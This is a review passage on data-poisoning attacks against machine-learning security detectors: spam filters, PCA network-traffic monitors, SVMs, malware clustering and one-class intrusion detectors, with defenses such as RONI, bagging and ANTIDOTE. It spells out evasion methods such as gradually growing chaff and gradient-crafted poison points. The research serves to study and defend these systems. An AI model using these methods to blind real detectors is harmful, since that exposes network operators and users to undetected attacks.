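The 2009 system also keeps updating after deployment. It uses the latest 25 micro-models, which cover about 75 hours, and drops the oldest each time it adds a new one. A model that never updated raised alarms on about 7% of traffic recorded months later. The updating system's alarm rate also rose at first but then fell below 1%. But Cretu-Ciocarlie and colleagues conceded that the system can't distinguish a legitimate change from an attack that slowly fills most of the micro-models.

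### Rejecting examples that do harm

*Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (2008), by Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, describes Reject On Negative Impact (RONI), which tests how each example affects a trained model. The researchers had attacked the spam filter SpamBayes with two kinds of spam. One contained a whole dictionary, to make the filter block most legitimate email, and the other contained words expected in a particular message.

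For each new email, RONI draws 20 training messages and 50 test messages at random from an existing pool. It trains the filter once on the 20 messages and once with the new email added, then compares how many mistakes the two versions make on the test messages. It does this for five different draws and rejects the email if it causes too many extra mistakes on average. The training sets have to be small because the effect of adding one email to 10,000 others would usually be too small to measure.

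Nelson and colleagues tested RONI on 120 ordinary spam messages and seven variants of the dictionary attack, with 15 repetitions of each. Every attack email caused the filter to misjudge at least 6.8 more legitimate messages on average, out of about 25 in each test set, while ordinary spam messages caused at most 4.4 extra mistakes. A threshold between these two numbers therefore caught every attack email without rejecting any ordinary spam. Checking labels would not have exposed the attack emails, because they were correctly labeled as spam.

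The researchers called this experiment preliminary, and the gap between 4.4 and 6.8 might close with more varied email. Even so, this defense compares well with their other one, which left the poisoned messages in the training data and adjusted the filter's thresholds. Adjusting the thresholds kept legitimate email out of the spam folder, but the filter marked almost all spam as "unsure" even when only 1% of the training messages were poisoned.

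RONI couldn't distinguish the focused attack from ordinary email, because the damage appears only when the targeted message arrives, and the 50 test messages may include nothing like it. Learning theory's guarantees on overall error have the same weakness. This weakness would be worse for an intrusion detector than for a spam filter, because the poison may be meant to hide an attack nobody has seen before.

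In April 2008, Justin Mason suggested on the SpamBayes mailing list that the defense might be worth implementing against the less targeted attack. Van Gasse (2008) replied in *interesting paper* that he already did something like it by intuition when training his filter by hand.

### Training on random resamples

Bagging, a general method for making classifiers more stable, trains many models on random resamples of the same data and combines their outputs. If the training set has 1,000 examples, each model trains on 1,000 random draws from it. The same example can be drawn more than once, so others are left out. Each example has a (1 − 1/1,000)^1,000, or about 37%, chance of being missing from a given resample.

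Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2011), in *Bagging classifiers for fighting poisoning attacks in adversarial classification tasks*, argued that poisoned examples are a kind of outlier. Earlier work had found that bagging reduces the influence of outliers, especially if the most extreme examples are less likely to be drawn. They tried bagging on a widely used spam filter and a web intrusion detection system, and reported that it looked very promising in preliminary results.

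The weights can greatly reduce the share of poison in each resample. If 100 of the 1,000 examples are poisoned, an ordinary resample contains about 10% poison. If each poisoned example is only a tenth as likely to be drawn as a clean one, the expected share falls to 10/(10 + 900), or 1.1%. That should help considerably with a learner that averages over its data. It would help Anagram much less, because a resample of 1,000 packets would still contain about 11 poisoned ones, and Anagram can be poisoned by a single packet.

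Time slices have an advantage over ordinary random resamples if the poison arrives in a burst. Forty copies of an attack in a single afternoon would affect only one or two of 25 micro-models, but almost every random resample would contain some of the copies. Certified ensembles, which came later, also limit how many models a poisoned example can affect.

### What an informed attacker would do

Sanitization by time slices assumes that attacks are brief, so an attacker who knows this can try to get around it by repeating the same bytes over many slices. With equal weights and a V of 0.35, the bytes have to appear in 17 of the latest 25 slices. At three hours per slice, this takes about two days, and against Anagram one packet per slice could be enough. A harmless request that contains most of an exploit's byte sequences would do, and if it raised an alarm at first, the shadow server would classify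 the alarm as false. Requiring more slices would slow the attacker down, but it would delay the acceptance of a new page on the site by just as much.

RONI needs a clean pool of examples. If the attacker has already poisoned the pool, the filter already performs badly before RONI adds the new email, so another attack email may seem to do little harm. Attackers could also divide a dictionary among ten emails, so that each does less damage and may stay under RONI's limit. Because SpamBayes scores each word separately, the attackers would need roughly ten times as many emails for the same effect. Nelson and colleagues tested neither approach.

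Weighted bagging relies on poison being rare and unusual. An attacker could send many similar examples, so that they no longer look isolated, or keep each one close to normal traffic, as in the gradual attacks on self-updating detectors. Giving unusual examples less weight also reduces the influence of rare but legitimate behavior on the models, which could cause more false alarms.

Combining the methods wouldn't necessarily stop the patient attacker. The 17 planted packets would pass the micro-models' vote. They would probably pass RONI too, since they needn't cause any mistakes on ordinary traffic or known attacks. If bagging then gave each packet a tenth of the normal weight, a resample as large as the original data would include a total of 1.7 draws of these packets on average. About 82% of the resamples would contain at least one, so most copies of Anagram would still learn to accept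 the exploit.

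## Poisoning a backbone traffic monitor and repairing it with robust statistics, 2009

Sanitization requires deciding which training examples are poisoned. Robust statistics avoid that decision by leaving the poison in the data and replacing the mean or the variance with an estimate that a small share of extreme values cannot move far. In 2009 a group from Berkeley and Intel showed how to poison a detector that monitors traffic across a whole network, then tried this defense on it.

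### A detector for a whole network

A backbone network carries traffic between cities, with a node in each city where traffic enters and leaves. All the traffic that enters at one node and leaves at another is called an origin-destination flow. These flows are far larger than the single connections that worm detectors called flows. A denial-of-service attack floods a victim with packets, which enlarges one of these flows. Operators usually measured only the total volume on each link, which combines many flows, so even a large jump in one flow could be hard to see.

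Lakhina, Crovella and Diot (2004), in *Diagnosing Network-Wide Traffic Anomalies*, analyzed traffic on all of a network's links together. Their detector records the volume on every link at regular intervals and subtracts each link's average. Principal component analysis (PCA) then finds the direction in which these measurements vary most, the direction at right angles to it that accounts for most of the remaining variance, and so on. Traffic on all links rises by day and falls at night, so a few of these directions, called components, account for most of the variation. In two networks with more than 40 links each, three or four components captured the vast majority of the variance.

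The detector treats the first few components as normal. It goes through the components in order, and as soon as one contains a spike of more than three standard deviations, it assigns that component and all later ones to the anomalous part. In the tests this always left four normal components. If y is a new set of link measurements and the columns of the matrix P are the normal components, the part they leave unexplained, called the residual, is

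r = y − PPᵀy.

The detector raises an alarm if the squared length of r exceeds a threshold. A formula called the Q-statistic computes this threshold from the variances of the anomalous components and the operator's desired false-alarm rate. It assumes that normal traffic follows a Gaussian distribution.

Lakhina and colleagues tested the detector on two weeks of data from Sprint's European network and one week from Abilene, a backbone for American universities. To check its results, they looked for large anomalies in the individual flows, which the detector didn't use. Judged against one of their two reference methods, the detector found 21 of 26 anomalies and raised 11 false alarms in about 3,000 normal intervals. Ten of the false alarms were on Abilene, where the false alarm rate was 1% instead of the intended 0.1%. They thought some of these were real anomalies that the reference method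 had missed in Abilene's noisier data.

They also worked out how large an anomaly has to be for the detector to be certain of catching it. If a flow crosses k links, the threshold for the length of r is δ, and s is the length of the residual that one unit in the flow's direction leaves (between 0 and 1), the detector is sure to catch a change of more than

2δ / (s√k)

in the flow. The normal components follow the directions of greatest variance, so s tends to be small for flows that vary a lot, and floods in those flows are harder to detect. Someone who can send traffic along a flow can also make it vary a lot.

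### Turning the main component

An invented example with two links, A and B, and one normal component illustrates this. Ordinary traffic averages 100 units on each link and varies independently, with a standard deviation of 10 on A and 2 on B. The main component points along A, so any deviation on B is residual. With a threshold of three standard deviations, the detector raises an alarm when traffic on B is more than 6 units from its average.

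The attacker's flow crosses both links, and a flood would add 30 units to each. The component accounts for the increase on A but leaves the 30 units on B unexplained, which is five times the threshold.

In the week before the flood, while the detector is collecting training data, the attacker sends extra traffic along the same flow. This extra traffic is known as chaff. In each interval the attacker adds either 20 units or nothing, with equal probability. The chaff has a variance of 100, which it adds to the variance of both links and to their covariance. The variances rise from 100 and 4 to 200 and 104, and the covariance from 0 to 100. The angle φ between the main component and link A then satisfies

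tan 2φ = 2 · 100 / (200 − 104),

which gives φ = 32.2°. The attacker's flow lies at 45°, since it affects both links equally. The same flood of 30 units now leaves a residual of only 30 · √2 · sin 12.8° = 9.4 units. The threshold has meanwhile risen to 19, because the chaff also increased the variance that the component doesn't explain. The detector therefore misses the flood, and would miss any flood of up to 61 units, about ten times the old limit.

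A single accidental five-minute spike of about 450 units in a week of training data adds as much variance as the attacker's chaff did. In *Sensitivity of PCA for Traffic Anomaly Detection* (2007), Ringberg, Soule and colleagues examined a week of traffic from Abilene and from Geant, a European research network, and reported that a large anomaly may contaminate the normal components even without an attacker. They also found that the false-positive rate was very sensitive to the number of normal components, and that identifying the flow behind an alarm was inherently difficult. Lakhina and colleagues had been more optimistic about this, having identified the right flow for 18 of the 21 anomalies above. *Applying PCA for Traffic Anomaly Detection* (2011) attributed the method's poor results to its failure to account for correlations between successive measurements.

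### Three attackers with different knowledge

Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2008), in *Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA*, tested deliberate poisoning on Abilene data. Their version of the network had 12 nodes, two of them in Atlanta, and 144 flows, counting those that enter and leave at the same node. They used measurements from 54 links every five minutes, or 2,016 sets a week. The attacker controls one node and plans a flood along one flow. In the week before the flood, the attacker sends extra traffic, called chaff, along that flow, and the detector trains on that week's traffic.

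The group followed this up with Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2009), in *Antidote*, and a fuller account in Nelson (2010), in *Behavior of Machine Learning Algorithms in Adversarial Environments*, his doctoral dissertation. These compare three attackers:

- An uninformed attacker knows nothing about current traffic and adds either a fixed amount θ or nothing, at random, as in the example.
- A locally informed attacker knows how much traffic is entering at the compromised node. If this is y(t) at time t and ȳ on average, the attacker adds (y(t) − ȳ)^θ when traffic is above average and nothing when it is below. A larger θ means more chaff.
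- A globally informed attacker knows the traffic on every link and can add chaff anywhere. This attacker chooses the chaff that creates as much variance as possible along the target flow for a given total volume.

The locally informed attacker benefits from timing chaff to rise and fall with ordinary traffic. If each has a standard deviation of 10, their sum has a variance of 400 when they move together, compared with 200 when they vary independently, for the same amount of chaff. The globally informed attacker is unrealistic but gives an idea of the worst case.

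Rubinstein and colleagues measured the success of the poisoning by the share of floods the detector missed. In the 2008 tests, the locally informed method raised this share more than the uninformed one. The table gives the main results.

| Extra traffic on the links of the attacked flow | Floods missed |
|---|---|
| None | 4% |
| 4% on average, for one week | 8% |
| 10% on average, for one week | 24% |
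| 5% more each week, for three weeks | 50% |

The percentages in the first column refer to all the traffic on those links. If the target flow makes up a tenth of that traffic, an increase of 10% means doubling the flow, which an operator who measured each flow separately would easily notice. Even with a 10% increase, the detector caught about three floods in four after a single week of poisoning, though that may not deter an attacker who can tolerate a few failures.

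Rubinstein and colleagues reported that using more normal components in the original detector didn't help against the poisoning. Each additional component reduces the residual and gives the chaff another direction to occupy.

### Poisoning over several weeks

In the two-link example, the old detector would have flagged the bursts of 20 units because its threshold was 6. An operator who removed flagged traffic before retraining would have removed most of the poison. The "boiling frog" version of the attack avoids this by starting with little chaff and adding more each week, much as gradual poisoning shifts the center of a simpler detector.

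Suppose the attacker sends bursts of 4 units in the first week, 8 in the second and 16 in the third, in half the intervals each week. The detector retrains every week on the traffic it has accepted. Ordinary variation pushes some bursts over the threshold, but the detector still accepts more than four fifths of them each week. If it trained on all of them, the smallest flood it could catch would grow from 6 units to about 9, then 15, then 40, so a flood of 30 units would get through in the fourth week. If the attacker had started with bursts of 16 units, nearly all of them would have raised alarms.

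On the Abilene data, a 5% increase each week adds up to about 16% after three weeks, when half the floods got through. Nelson compared schedules in which the chaff grew by a factor of 1.01, 1.02, 1.05 or 1.15 a week. The two faster schedules significantly increased the share of missed floods within a few weeks. The slower ones took many weeks to do the same but were stealthier. An attacker with no deadline can therefore choose a pace that the weekly filter hardly detects.

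### Measuring spread with medians

PCA is easy to poison because it looks for variance, and variance depends on the squares of the deviations. A robust alternative is the median absolute deviation (MAD). To compute it, take the median of the data, find how far each value lies from it, and take the median of those distances:

MAD = medianᵢ |xᵢ − medianⱼ xⱼ|.

The seven measurements 96, 98, 99, 100, 101, 103 and 104 have a median of 100. Their distances from it are 0, 1, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 4, and the median of these distances, the MAD, is 2. The standard deviation is 2.6. If an attacker replaces the 104 with 1,000, the standard deviation rises to 315. The median is still 100 and the MAD is still 2, because raising a number that is already above the middle one does not change the middle one.

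The breakdown point of an estimate is the share of the data that an attacker must replace to make the estimate arbitrarily wrong. For the mean and the standard deviation it is effectively zero, since one value is enough. For the median and the MAD it is one half, the highest possible for estimates of this kind. If the attacker replaces three of the seven measurements (101, 103 and 104) with 1,000, the median stays at 100 and the MAD doubles to 4. Larger replacements would not raise it further. If the attacker also replaces the 100 with 1,000, the median becomes 1,000 and the MAD falls to zero, since most of the values are now identical.

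A high breakdown point limits the damage from poisoning but does not prevent it. An attacker who controls less than half of the data can still bias the result, which may be enough if the attack needs only a small change.

### ANTIDOTE

The repaired detector, ANTIDOTE, keeps the general design of Lakhina and colleagues' and changes how it finds the components and sets the threshold.

It finds the components with PCA-Grid, an algorithm by the statisticians Christophe Croux, Peter Filzmoser and Rosário Oliveira. The first component is the direction along which the projected measurements have the largest MAD. The algorithm then removes that direction from the data and looks for the next component among the directions at right angles to it.

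Ordinary PCA can find its components with standard matrix calculations, but no such method exists for the MAD, so PCA-Grid has to search for directions. In two dimensions, a direction is an angle, so the algorithm tries a grid of angles, then a finer grid around the best one. With more dimensions, it repeats this search in one plane after another, each time turning its current best direction toward or away from one of the axes. The result is approximate because the search may miss a better direction.

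In the two-link example, suppose the attacker sends bursts of 33 units in one interval out of ten. The variance of this chaff is again 100, so ordinary PCA turns by the same 32°. The robust component stays on link A because the direction with the largest MAD depends mainly on the 90% of intervals without chaff. All 30 units of a 30-unit flood on B then remain in the residual.

With the old kind of threshold, the detector would still miss the flood, because the chaff raises the standard deviation on B from 2 to about 10, which puts a threshold of three standard deviations at 31. Nelson's histograms of real residuals show a different problem. The Q-statistic set the threshold for PCA-Grid's residuals so low that the detector would have raised alarms on too much normal traffic.

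ANTIDOTE therefore fits a Laplace distribution, which has heavier tails than a Gaussian, to the sizes of the residuals. It uses their median and MAD for the fit, so a few extreme residuals have little influence. For a false-alarm rate of α, the threshold is

median + MAD · ln(1/(2α)) / ln 2.

With α = 0.1%, the threshold is the median plus about nine times the MAD. In the example, this is about 10 units with the chaff and 9 without it. Nelson found that both formulas gave nearly the same threshold on the residuals of ordinary PCA, where the Q-statistic works well.

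### Performance with and without poison

A lower threshold catches more floods but raises more false alarms, so comparing two detectors at a single threshold can mislead. Nelson compared them across all thresholds. One summary of performance across thresholds is the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the probability that a random flood gets a higher score than a random normal interval. A perfect detector has an AUC of 1, and one that guesses at random has an AUC of 0.5.

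Without poison, ANTIDOTE and the original detector performed similarly. With 10% chaff from the locally informed attacker, the original detector's balance between missed floods and false alarms became much worse, while ANTIDOTE's changed only slightly. Joseph, Nelson and colleagues (2019) also reported in a later book chapter, *Integrity Attack Case Study*, that the robust detector kept a significantly lower false-positive rate under poisoning.

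ANTIDOTE also removed a weakness that ordinary PCA had even without poisoning. Over 24 weeks of data, two flows between Chicago and Los Angeles consistently had small residuals under ordinary PCA, so floods along them had a good chance of escaping detection. Under PCA-Grid, these flows had large residuals. Only the flow that enters and leaves at Washington remained moderately vulnerable, as it was under ordinary PCA.

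### Attacks aimed at the median

The attackers in these experiments tried to increase variance, which is the right goal against ordinary PCA. For a given amount of chaff, the best way to do this is to send it in rare, large bursts. In Nelson's plot of a globally informed attack, some of the poisoned points lay too far from the rest of the data to be shown. Such points have especially little effect on the MAD, so part of ANTIDOTE's success may come from being tested against poison designed for a different detector.

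An attacker who knows the detector uses the MAD would send smaller bursts more often. If the attacker in the two-link example goes back to sending 20 units in half of all intervals, the direction with the largest MAD points almost exactly along the attacker's flow. The robust component then explains a flood of any size. The table compares the two detectors in the example.

| Chaff in the training week | Average extra traffic per link | Smallest flood ordinary PCA catches | Smallest flood the robust version catches |
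|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 units | 6 units | 9 units |
| 33 units, one interval in ten | 3.3 units | 61 units | 10 units |
| 20 units, half the intervals | 10 units | 61 units | practically none |

The breakdown point refers to the share of intervals that contain chaff. An attacker who controls one node can send a little chaff in every interval and so exceed the limit of one half, even if the chaff adds only a few percent to the traffic. The attacker must still send more chaff to overcome the defense, since the frequent bursts require three times as much as the rare ones.

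The example also exaggerates the danger, because the attacker's flow crosses every link in it and the chaff varies as much as the traffic on the busiest link. On Abilene, chaff in one of 144 flows has to compete with the ordinary variation of the whole network. How much chaff a well-informed attacker would need on Abilene has to be measured, and tests with chaff designed to raise variance don't measure it.

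ANTIDOTE also has difficulty with legitimate changes in traffic. If a university starts sending nightly backups across the country, the median will treat them as outliers for as long as they occupy a small part of the week, so ANTIDOTE will keep raising alarms about them, whereas ordinary PCA would soon adapt. An attacker could perhaps exploit this to cause false alarms. In 2008 Rubinstein and colleagues left attacks on the false-positive rate to future work.

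The evidence also comes from one type of detector on one network. Abilene carried mostly university traffic, and Lakhina and colleagues had already found it noisier than Sprint's commercial network. Estimating a few components from 54 link volumes is a small problem by later standards. The search for good directions becomes harder as the number of features grows, and robust estimates with guarantees that remain useful in high dimensions were developed only later. Anagram has no obvious equivalent of the MAD, since it uses no average that a median could replace.

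## Poisoning support vector machines, 2011 to 2015

Researchers had designed nearly every earlier poisoning attack by hand for one particular detector. Between 2011 and 2015, they began using computers to search for the most harmful training data, starting with attacks on the support vector machine (SVM), a widely used classifier.

### The margin and the support vectors

A linear SVM computes f(x) = w·x + b from an example's features x and classifies the example by the sign of the result. Let the label y be +1 for an attack and −1 for a harmless example. If several boundaries separate the two classes, the SVM picks the one with the widest margin, which is the empty strip between the classes. The strip is 2/‖w‖ wide, so a wide margin means small weights w. If no boundary separates the classes, the SVM accepts some errors at a price. Training minimizes

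½‖w‖² + C · Σᵢ max(0, 1 − yᵢ f(xᵢ)),

where the sum is the hinge loss over the training examples and C sets the price of errors.

The solution has the form w = Σᵢ αᵢ yᵢ xᵢ, with each αᵢ between 0 and C. Examples on the correct side and outside the margin have αᵢ = 0, so removing them does not change the solution. Only the remaining examples, called support vectors, determine the boundary. *Infinity-norm support vector machines against adversarial label contamination* identifies this reliance on a subset of the data as a security risk.

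Suppose a detector counts the unusual characters in a request. Its training data are harmless requests with 1, 2 and 3 such characters and attacks with 7, 8 and 9, and C is 1. The boundary lies halfway between 3 and 7, at 5. An attacker adds a copy of the request with 9 unusual characters and labels it harmless. The boundary moves to 5.5, and the SVM still classifies all six original requests correctly. If the added request has 20 unusual characters instead, w falls to zero and the SVM classifies everything as harmless. In both cases the added request has the maximum weight, an α of 1. C limits this weight, but the request can lie any distance away, and its contribution to w is the product of the weight and the distance.

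SVMs can also draw curved boundaries. They then replace the product xᵢ·x with a kernel K(xᵢ, x), a function that measures how similar two examples are:

f(x) = Σᵢ αᵢ yᵢ K(xᵢ, x) + b.

The popular RBF kernel, exp(−γ‖xᵢ − x‖²/2), equals 1 for identical examples and falls toward 0 as they move apart.

### Flipped labels

In *Support Vector Machines Under Adversarial Label Noise*, Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2011) studied an attacker who changes the labels of training examples but not the examples themselves. They used rules of thumb to choose which labels to flip, and proposed a defense that corrects the table of similarities between training examples. The correction assumes each label is wrong independently with probability μ. The expected product of two different examples' labels is then (1 − 2μ)² times its true value, while a label multiplied by itself is always 1. The defense therefore multiplies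 the entries for pairs of different examples by (1 − 2μ)², which is 0.64 for μ = 10%. This penalizes a large weight α on any single example more heavily, so the SVM spreads the weight over more examples.

Xiao, Xiao and Eckert (2012), in *Adversarial Label Flips Attack on Support Vector Machines*, defined the attacker's problem as finding the label flips, within a fixed budget, that make the retrained SVM perform worst on test data. Each flip changes the SVM, so the effect of one flip depends on all the others. There are more than 7 × 10³⁰ ways to choose 20 labels out of 300, and the researchers gave up on an exhaustive search after a month on a 12-core machine.

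Their algorithm, ALFA, solves an easier problem. It looks for a set of labels that the original SVM fits badly but a retrained SVM would fit well. ALFA includes every example twice, once with each label, and gives each copy a weight between 0 and 1. It trains an SVM on the weighted copies, then shifts weight, within the budget, toward the labels that the new SVM fits better than the original one did. The weights settle after five to ten rounds, and ALFA then flips the labels of the examples whose falsely labeled copies have the most weight. This took about three seconds with 300 examples.

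Xiao and colleagues compared ALFA with three simple strategies on ten public datasets, with 200 training examples each. The table shows what share of the labels each strategy had to flip before the SVM was wrong half the time, which is no better than guessing. The figures are averages over the datasets.

| Labels flipped | Linear SVM | SVM with RBF kernel |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 41.6% | 26.9% |
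| Nearest to the boundary first | 70.8% | 62.9% |
| Furthest from the boundary first | 27.5% | 17.2% |
| Chosen by ALFA | 27.3% | 11.0% |

ALFA clearly helps the attacker against an SVM with the RBF kernel. Against the linear SVM, it does no better on average than flipping the labels furthest from the boundary, although Xiao and colleagues wrote that it needed fewer flips with both kernels. The RBF kernel may be less fragile than its results suggest. On one dataset with only 100 training examples, flipping 2.5% of the labels at random was enough, which suggests that the clean SVM was already little better than guessing. The share of labels ALFA had to flip rose with the size of the training set on nearly all the datasets.

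The 2011 defense withstood random label flips, but ALFA still damaged it badly. This is unsurprising, since the defense's correction assumes independent errors and ALFA chooses its flips for their combined effect.

### Searching for the worst point

A year after their paper on labels, the same three researchers let the attacker design the example itself. Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2012), in *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, considered an attacker who adds one example x_c with a fixed label y_c. The attacker also has a set of validation examples and wants the SVM to do as badly as possible on them after training on the poisoned data. The quantity to maximize is

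L(x_c) = Σₖ max(0, 1 − yₖ f(xₖ)),

where the sum runs over the validation examples and f is the SVM trained with x_c included.

An attacker could find a good direction for moving x_c by trial and error, but for an image of 784 pixels this would mean changing one pixel at a time and retraining the SVM 784 times for a single step. The gradient of L gives the direction in one calculation. A small movement of x_c affects f(xₖ) in three ways. It changes the similarity between x_c and xₖ, the weights α of the other support vectors, and the offset b. The first change follows directly from the kernel. The other two follow from conditions that every fully trained SVM meets:

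yₛ f(xₛ) = 1 for each support vector s on the edge of the margin, and Σⱼ αⱼ yⱼ = 0.

These equations must remain true as x_c moves, so their derivatives with respect to x_c are zero. Writing Q_ij for yᵢ yⱼ K(xᵢ, xⱼ), this gives

Q_ss · ∂α/∂x_c + α_c · ∂Q_sc/∂x_c + yₛ · ∂b/∂x_c = 0 and yₛᵀ · ∂α/∂x_c = 0.

This is a small system of linear equations, with one unknown for each support vector on the edge of the margin and one for b. Its solution supplies the missing parts of the gradient,

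∂L/∂x_c = −Σₖ [Q_ks · ∂α/∂x_c + α_c · ∂Q_kc/∂x_c + yₖ · ∂b/∂x_c],

where the sum includes only validation examples with a loss above zero. (The printed formula lacks the minus sign.)

The attack starts by copying an example from the class the attacker wants the SVM to misclassify and flipping its label. It then moves the copy a small step along the gradient, updates the SVM, and repeats this until the loss stops rising. Each update adjusts the previous solution, which takes much less computation than training from scratch. The steps have to be small because the equations hold only while the same support vectors stay on the edge of the margin. If α_c drops to zero, the added example no longer affects the SVM and the attack gets stuck.

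The attack also works with nonlinear kernels, because x_c enters the gradient only through the derivative of the kernel. The derivative of K(xᵢ, x_c) is xᵢ for the linear kernel and γ · K(xᵢ, x_c) · (xᵢ − x_c) for the RBF kernel. Both are directions in the space of the original features, such as pixels. According to Biggio and colleagues, earlier attacks on learners with nonlinear kernels could only calculate a point in the kernel's abstract space, so the attacker still had to find a real input that matched it.

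### One point among a hundred digits

The first test used two overlapping clusters of points in a plane, with 25 training points in each. Even the best possible classifier would misclassify about 2.6% of new points from these clusters. In Biggio and colleagues' plots, one added point could raise the error to about 6% with the linear kernel and 3.5% with the RBF kernel. With the linear kernel, the point moved outward until it hit the corner of the square the researchers had confined it to. Without that limit it would have kept moving outward, like the request with 20 unusual characters.

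The second test used MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and linear SVMs that distinguished 7 from 1, 9 from 8, or 4 from 0. Each SVM was trained on 100 images, and the attacker had 500 validation images. Adding one image raised the error from 2–5% to 15–20%. The 2–5% already includes the effect of the flipped label, so the increase came from altering the image. As the attack went on, the lower part of a 7 labeled as a 1 straightened, and the bottom of a 9 labeled as an 8 became rounder.

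One poisoned image among 101 is about 1% of the training set. Kearns and Li's bound makes only about 1% error unavoidable at that poison fraction, so most of the damage came from how the SVM learns. The SVM minimizes a convex penalty, and Long and Servedio had shown in 2011 that such learners tolerate little malicious noise.

The 15–20% figure comes from individual runs that Biggio and colleagues showed as examples. In repeated runs with up to about 8% poison, the average error grew steadily as they added poisoned images, but individual runs varied a lot. A hundred images is also very little training data for 784 pixels, so each image has more influence than it would in a large training set.

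Biggio and colleagues assumed that the attacker knows the learning algorithm and the training data. They called knowing the training data generally unrealistic, but suggested that the attacker could substitute similar data from the same source. The attacker also has to control the label. A spammer can send any message, but the recipients decide whether it counts as spam. The attacker then has to turn the calculated features into a real object, which is easy for an image but much harder for a program or an email.

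### One optimization inside another

The method used to attack SVMs works for other learners too. The attacker looks for the permitted training set that does the most damage, given that the learner will fit its best model to whichever set it receives. Attacking a different learner changes the training problem that the learner solves, but the attacker's search stays much the same.

Mei and Zhu (2015), in *Using Machine Teaching to Identify Optimal Training-Set Attacks on Machine Learners*, derived gradient-based poisoning attacks for a broad family of learners. The trained model must satisfy optimality conditions like the SVM's, which define it implicitly as a function of the training data, so the attacker can differentiate that function without having a formula for it. Mei and Zhu demonstrated attacks on SVMs, logistic regression and linear regression.

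They borrowed the framework from machine teaching, the study of how a teacher who knows a student's learning method should choose examples. In the slides for a talk, Zhu (2015), in *Machine Teaching*, gave the general form as

minimize R(θ) + λ·E(D) over training sets D, where θ = A(D).

A is the student's learning algorithm, θ is the model it learns from D, R measures how far θ is from what the teacher wants, and E is the effort of providing D. A poisoner is a teacher with a harmful goal, and E could be the number of examples added or the risk of discovery. The problem is NP-hard in general, so these methods usually find a damaging attack without proving that it is the most damaging one, and certificates against the worst case came later.

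### Choosing features for PDF malware

Security systems often start with far more features than they need and let an algorithm select the useful ones. In *Is Feature Selection Secure against Training Data Poisoning?*, Xiao, Biggio and colleagues (2015) attacked three methods that do this while training a linear classifier. Each minimizes the average squared error plus a penalty on the weights. LASSO penalizes the sum of their absolute values, which pushes many weights to exactly zero and so discards those features. Ridge regression penalizes the sum of their squares, which keeps most weights small but not zero. The elastic net combines the two penalties.

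The classifiers had to recognize malicious PDF files from the counts of 114 keywords. The researchers capped each count at 20 so that an attacker could not gain unlimited influence over the training by adding keywords. They trained on 300 files, tested on 5,000, and averaged the results over five repetitions. The attack used the same kind of gradient as the SVM attack, but repeatedly readjusted each poisoned example in turn.

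When 20% of the training data was poison, LASSO's error rose from 2% to 20%. The other two methods did slightly better. Copying random files and flipping their labels did far less harm. The choice of features broke down much sooner. Xiao and colleagues compared the k features selected before and after poisoning by means of the index

(r·d − k²) / (k·(d − k)),

where r is the number of features the two selections share and d is the total number. It is 1 for identical selections and 0 for the overlap expected by chance. With k = 30 and d = 114, chance alone gives an overlap of about eight features. LASSO's index came close to zero with less than 5% poison. Ridge regression held up better, probably because it spreads its weights over many features, just as the 2011 defense for SVMs spreads reliance over many examples.

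The attack worked about as well when the attacker had only a substitute set of 300 files from the same source, which removes the least realistic assumption of the 2012 attack. The other two assumptions remain, because the experiment let the attacker set the labels and worked with keyword counts. Xiao and colleagues overstated their result when they concluded that attackers can completely control which features the algorithm selects. They made the selection nearly random, but didn't try to make the algorithm select particular features.

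### Bridges between malware families

Clustering uses no labels, so an attacker can poison it without controlling them. Malheur, an open-source tool, runs malware in a monitored environment, records which kinds of system call each program makes, and groups programs that behave alike. *Poisoning Behavioral Malware Clustering* (Biggio, Rieck and colleagues, 2014) attacked a version that repeatedly merged the two closest groups until the nearest members of any two groups were further apart than a cutoff. Anyone can supply samples for such a tool by uploading malware to a public analysis service.

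The attack places a new sample between two groups, close enough to both to link them. Suppose two programs each perform ten kinds of action, eight of them in common. On Malheur's scale they are 0.63 apart, more than the cutoff of 0.49 that the tool used on its original dataset. A new program that performs all twelve actions is 0.42 from each, so Malheur merges the two groups. The attacker can make this program by adding two harmless actions to working malware, without removing anything it needs.

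On Malheur's original data, from 2009 or earlier, 2% of such samples reduced the number of groups from 40 to 5, and 5% put everything in a single group. Samples with random additions did almost nothing, because each formed a group of its own. On 657 samples from five malware families of 2013, the attack merged some groups and then stalled, because the best available bridges were too far from the groups they had to join. Biggio and colleagues thought the smaller number of features might be the reason, but there were only seven fewer (78 against 85). They also gave the attacker full knowledge of the data and switched off a shortcut that Malheur can use for speed, so the results don't show how well the attack would work with the shortcut on. Malheur's clustering method is hierarchical, and *Malware Clustering in the Wild* (2026) describes such methods as increasingly prominent in malware analysis.

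### One-class machines in intrusion detectors

The digit experiments show how much harm one example can do when the attacker sets its label. Anomaly detectors such as PAYL train without labels, as does the one-class SVM, which draws a boundary around most of the training data and raises an alarm for anything outside. A setting ν caps the share of the training data that can fall outside. If ν is 5% and attacks make up 10% of the data, at least half of those attacks end up inside the boundary or on it.

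Zhang, Cushing and Grosso (2022), in *Defending OC-SVM based IDS from poisoning attacks*, tested a one-class SVM detector on records of the system calls that programs make to Linux. They represented each record by how often each call occurred and added real attack records to the normal training data. The simplest strategy, inserting the attacks furthest outside the detector's boundary, worked best for the attacker. With poison equal to less than 10% of the normal data, accuracy fell as low as 50% on a test set with equal numbers of normal and attack records. Attacks close to the boundary did harm only when enough of them were added. ALFA, adapted to one-class machines, gave erratic results and did less damage than the simplest strategy.

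These results support the general worry about SVMs in detectors, but they don't show that one well-placed example among a hundred is enough, because the smallest amount of poison tested was 5%. The experiment also seems to have used some attack records both as poison and as test cases. One dataset had 833 normal records and 91 records of an attack that adds a user account. Reserving a tenth of the normal records and an equal number of attack records for testing leaves only eight attack records, but 5% poison requires about 37. A detector that has trained on a record will tend to accept it later. Getting a record accepted this way is a realistic aim for an intruder who plans to repeat one attack, but it is weaker evidence about whether poisoning hides new attacks.

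Zhang and colleagues undid nearly all the damage by removing outliers before training. Their filter kept a record if at least 100 others lay within a set distance of it, or if it was a neighbor of such a record. For the user-account attack, the filter restored accuracy to 84%, compared with 85% before poisoning. It worked because the attack records lay well away from the normal ones. But the filter links each record to its neighbors, so an attacker who can craft records that lie in the gap might bridge it, as in the attack on Malheur. None of the three strategies tested did that.

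## The early defenses against attackers who know them, 2017 to 2026

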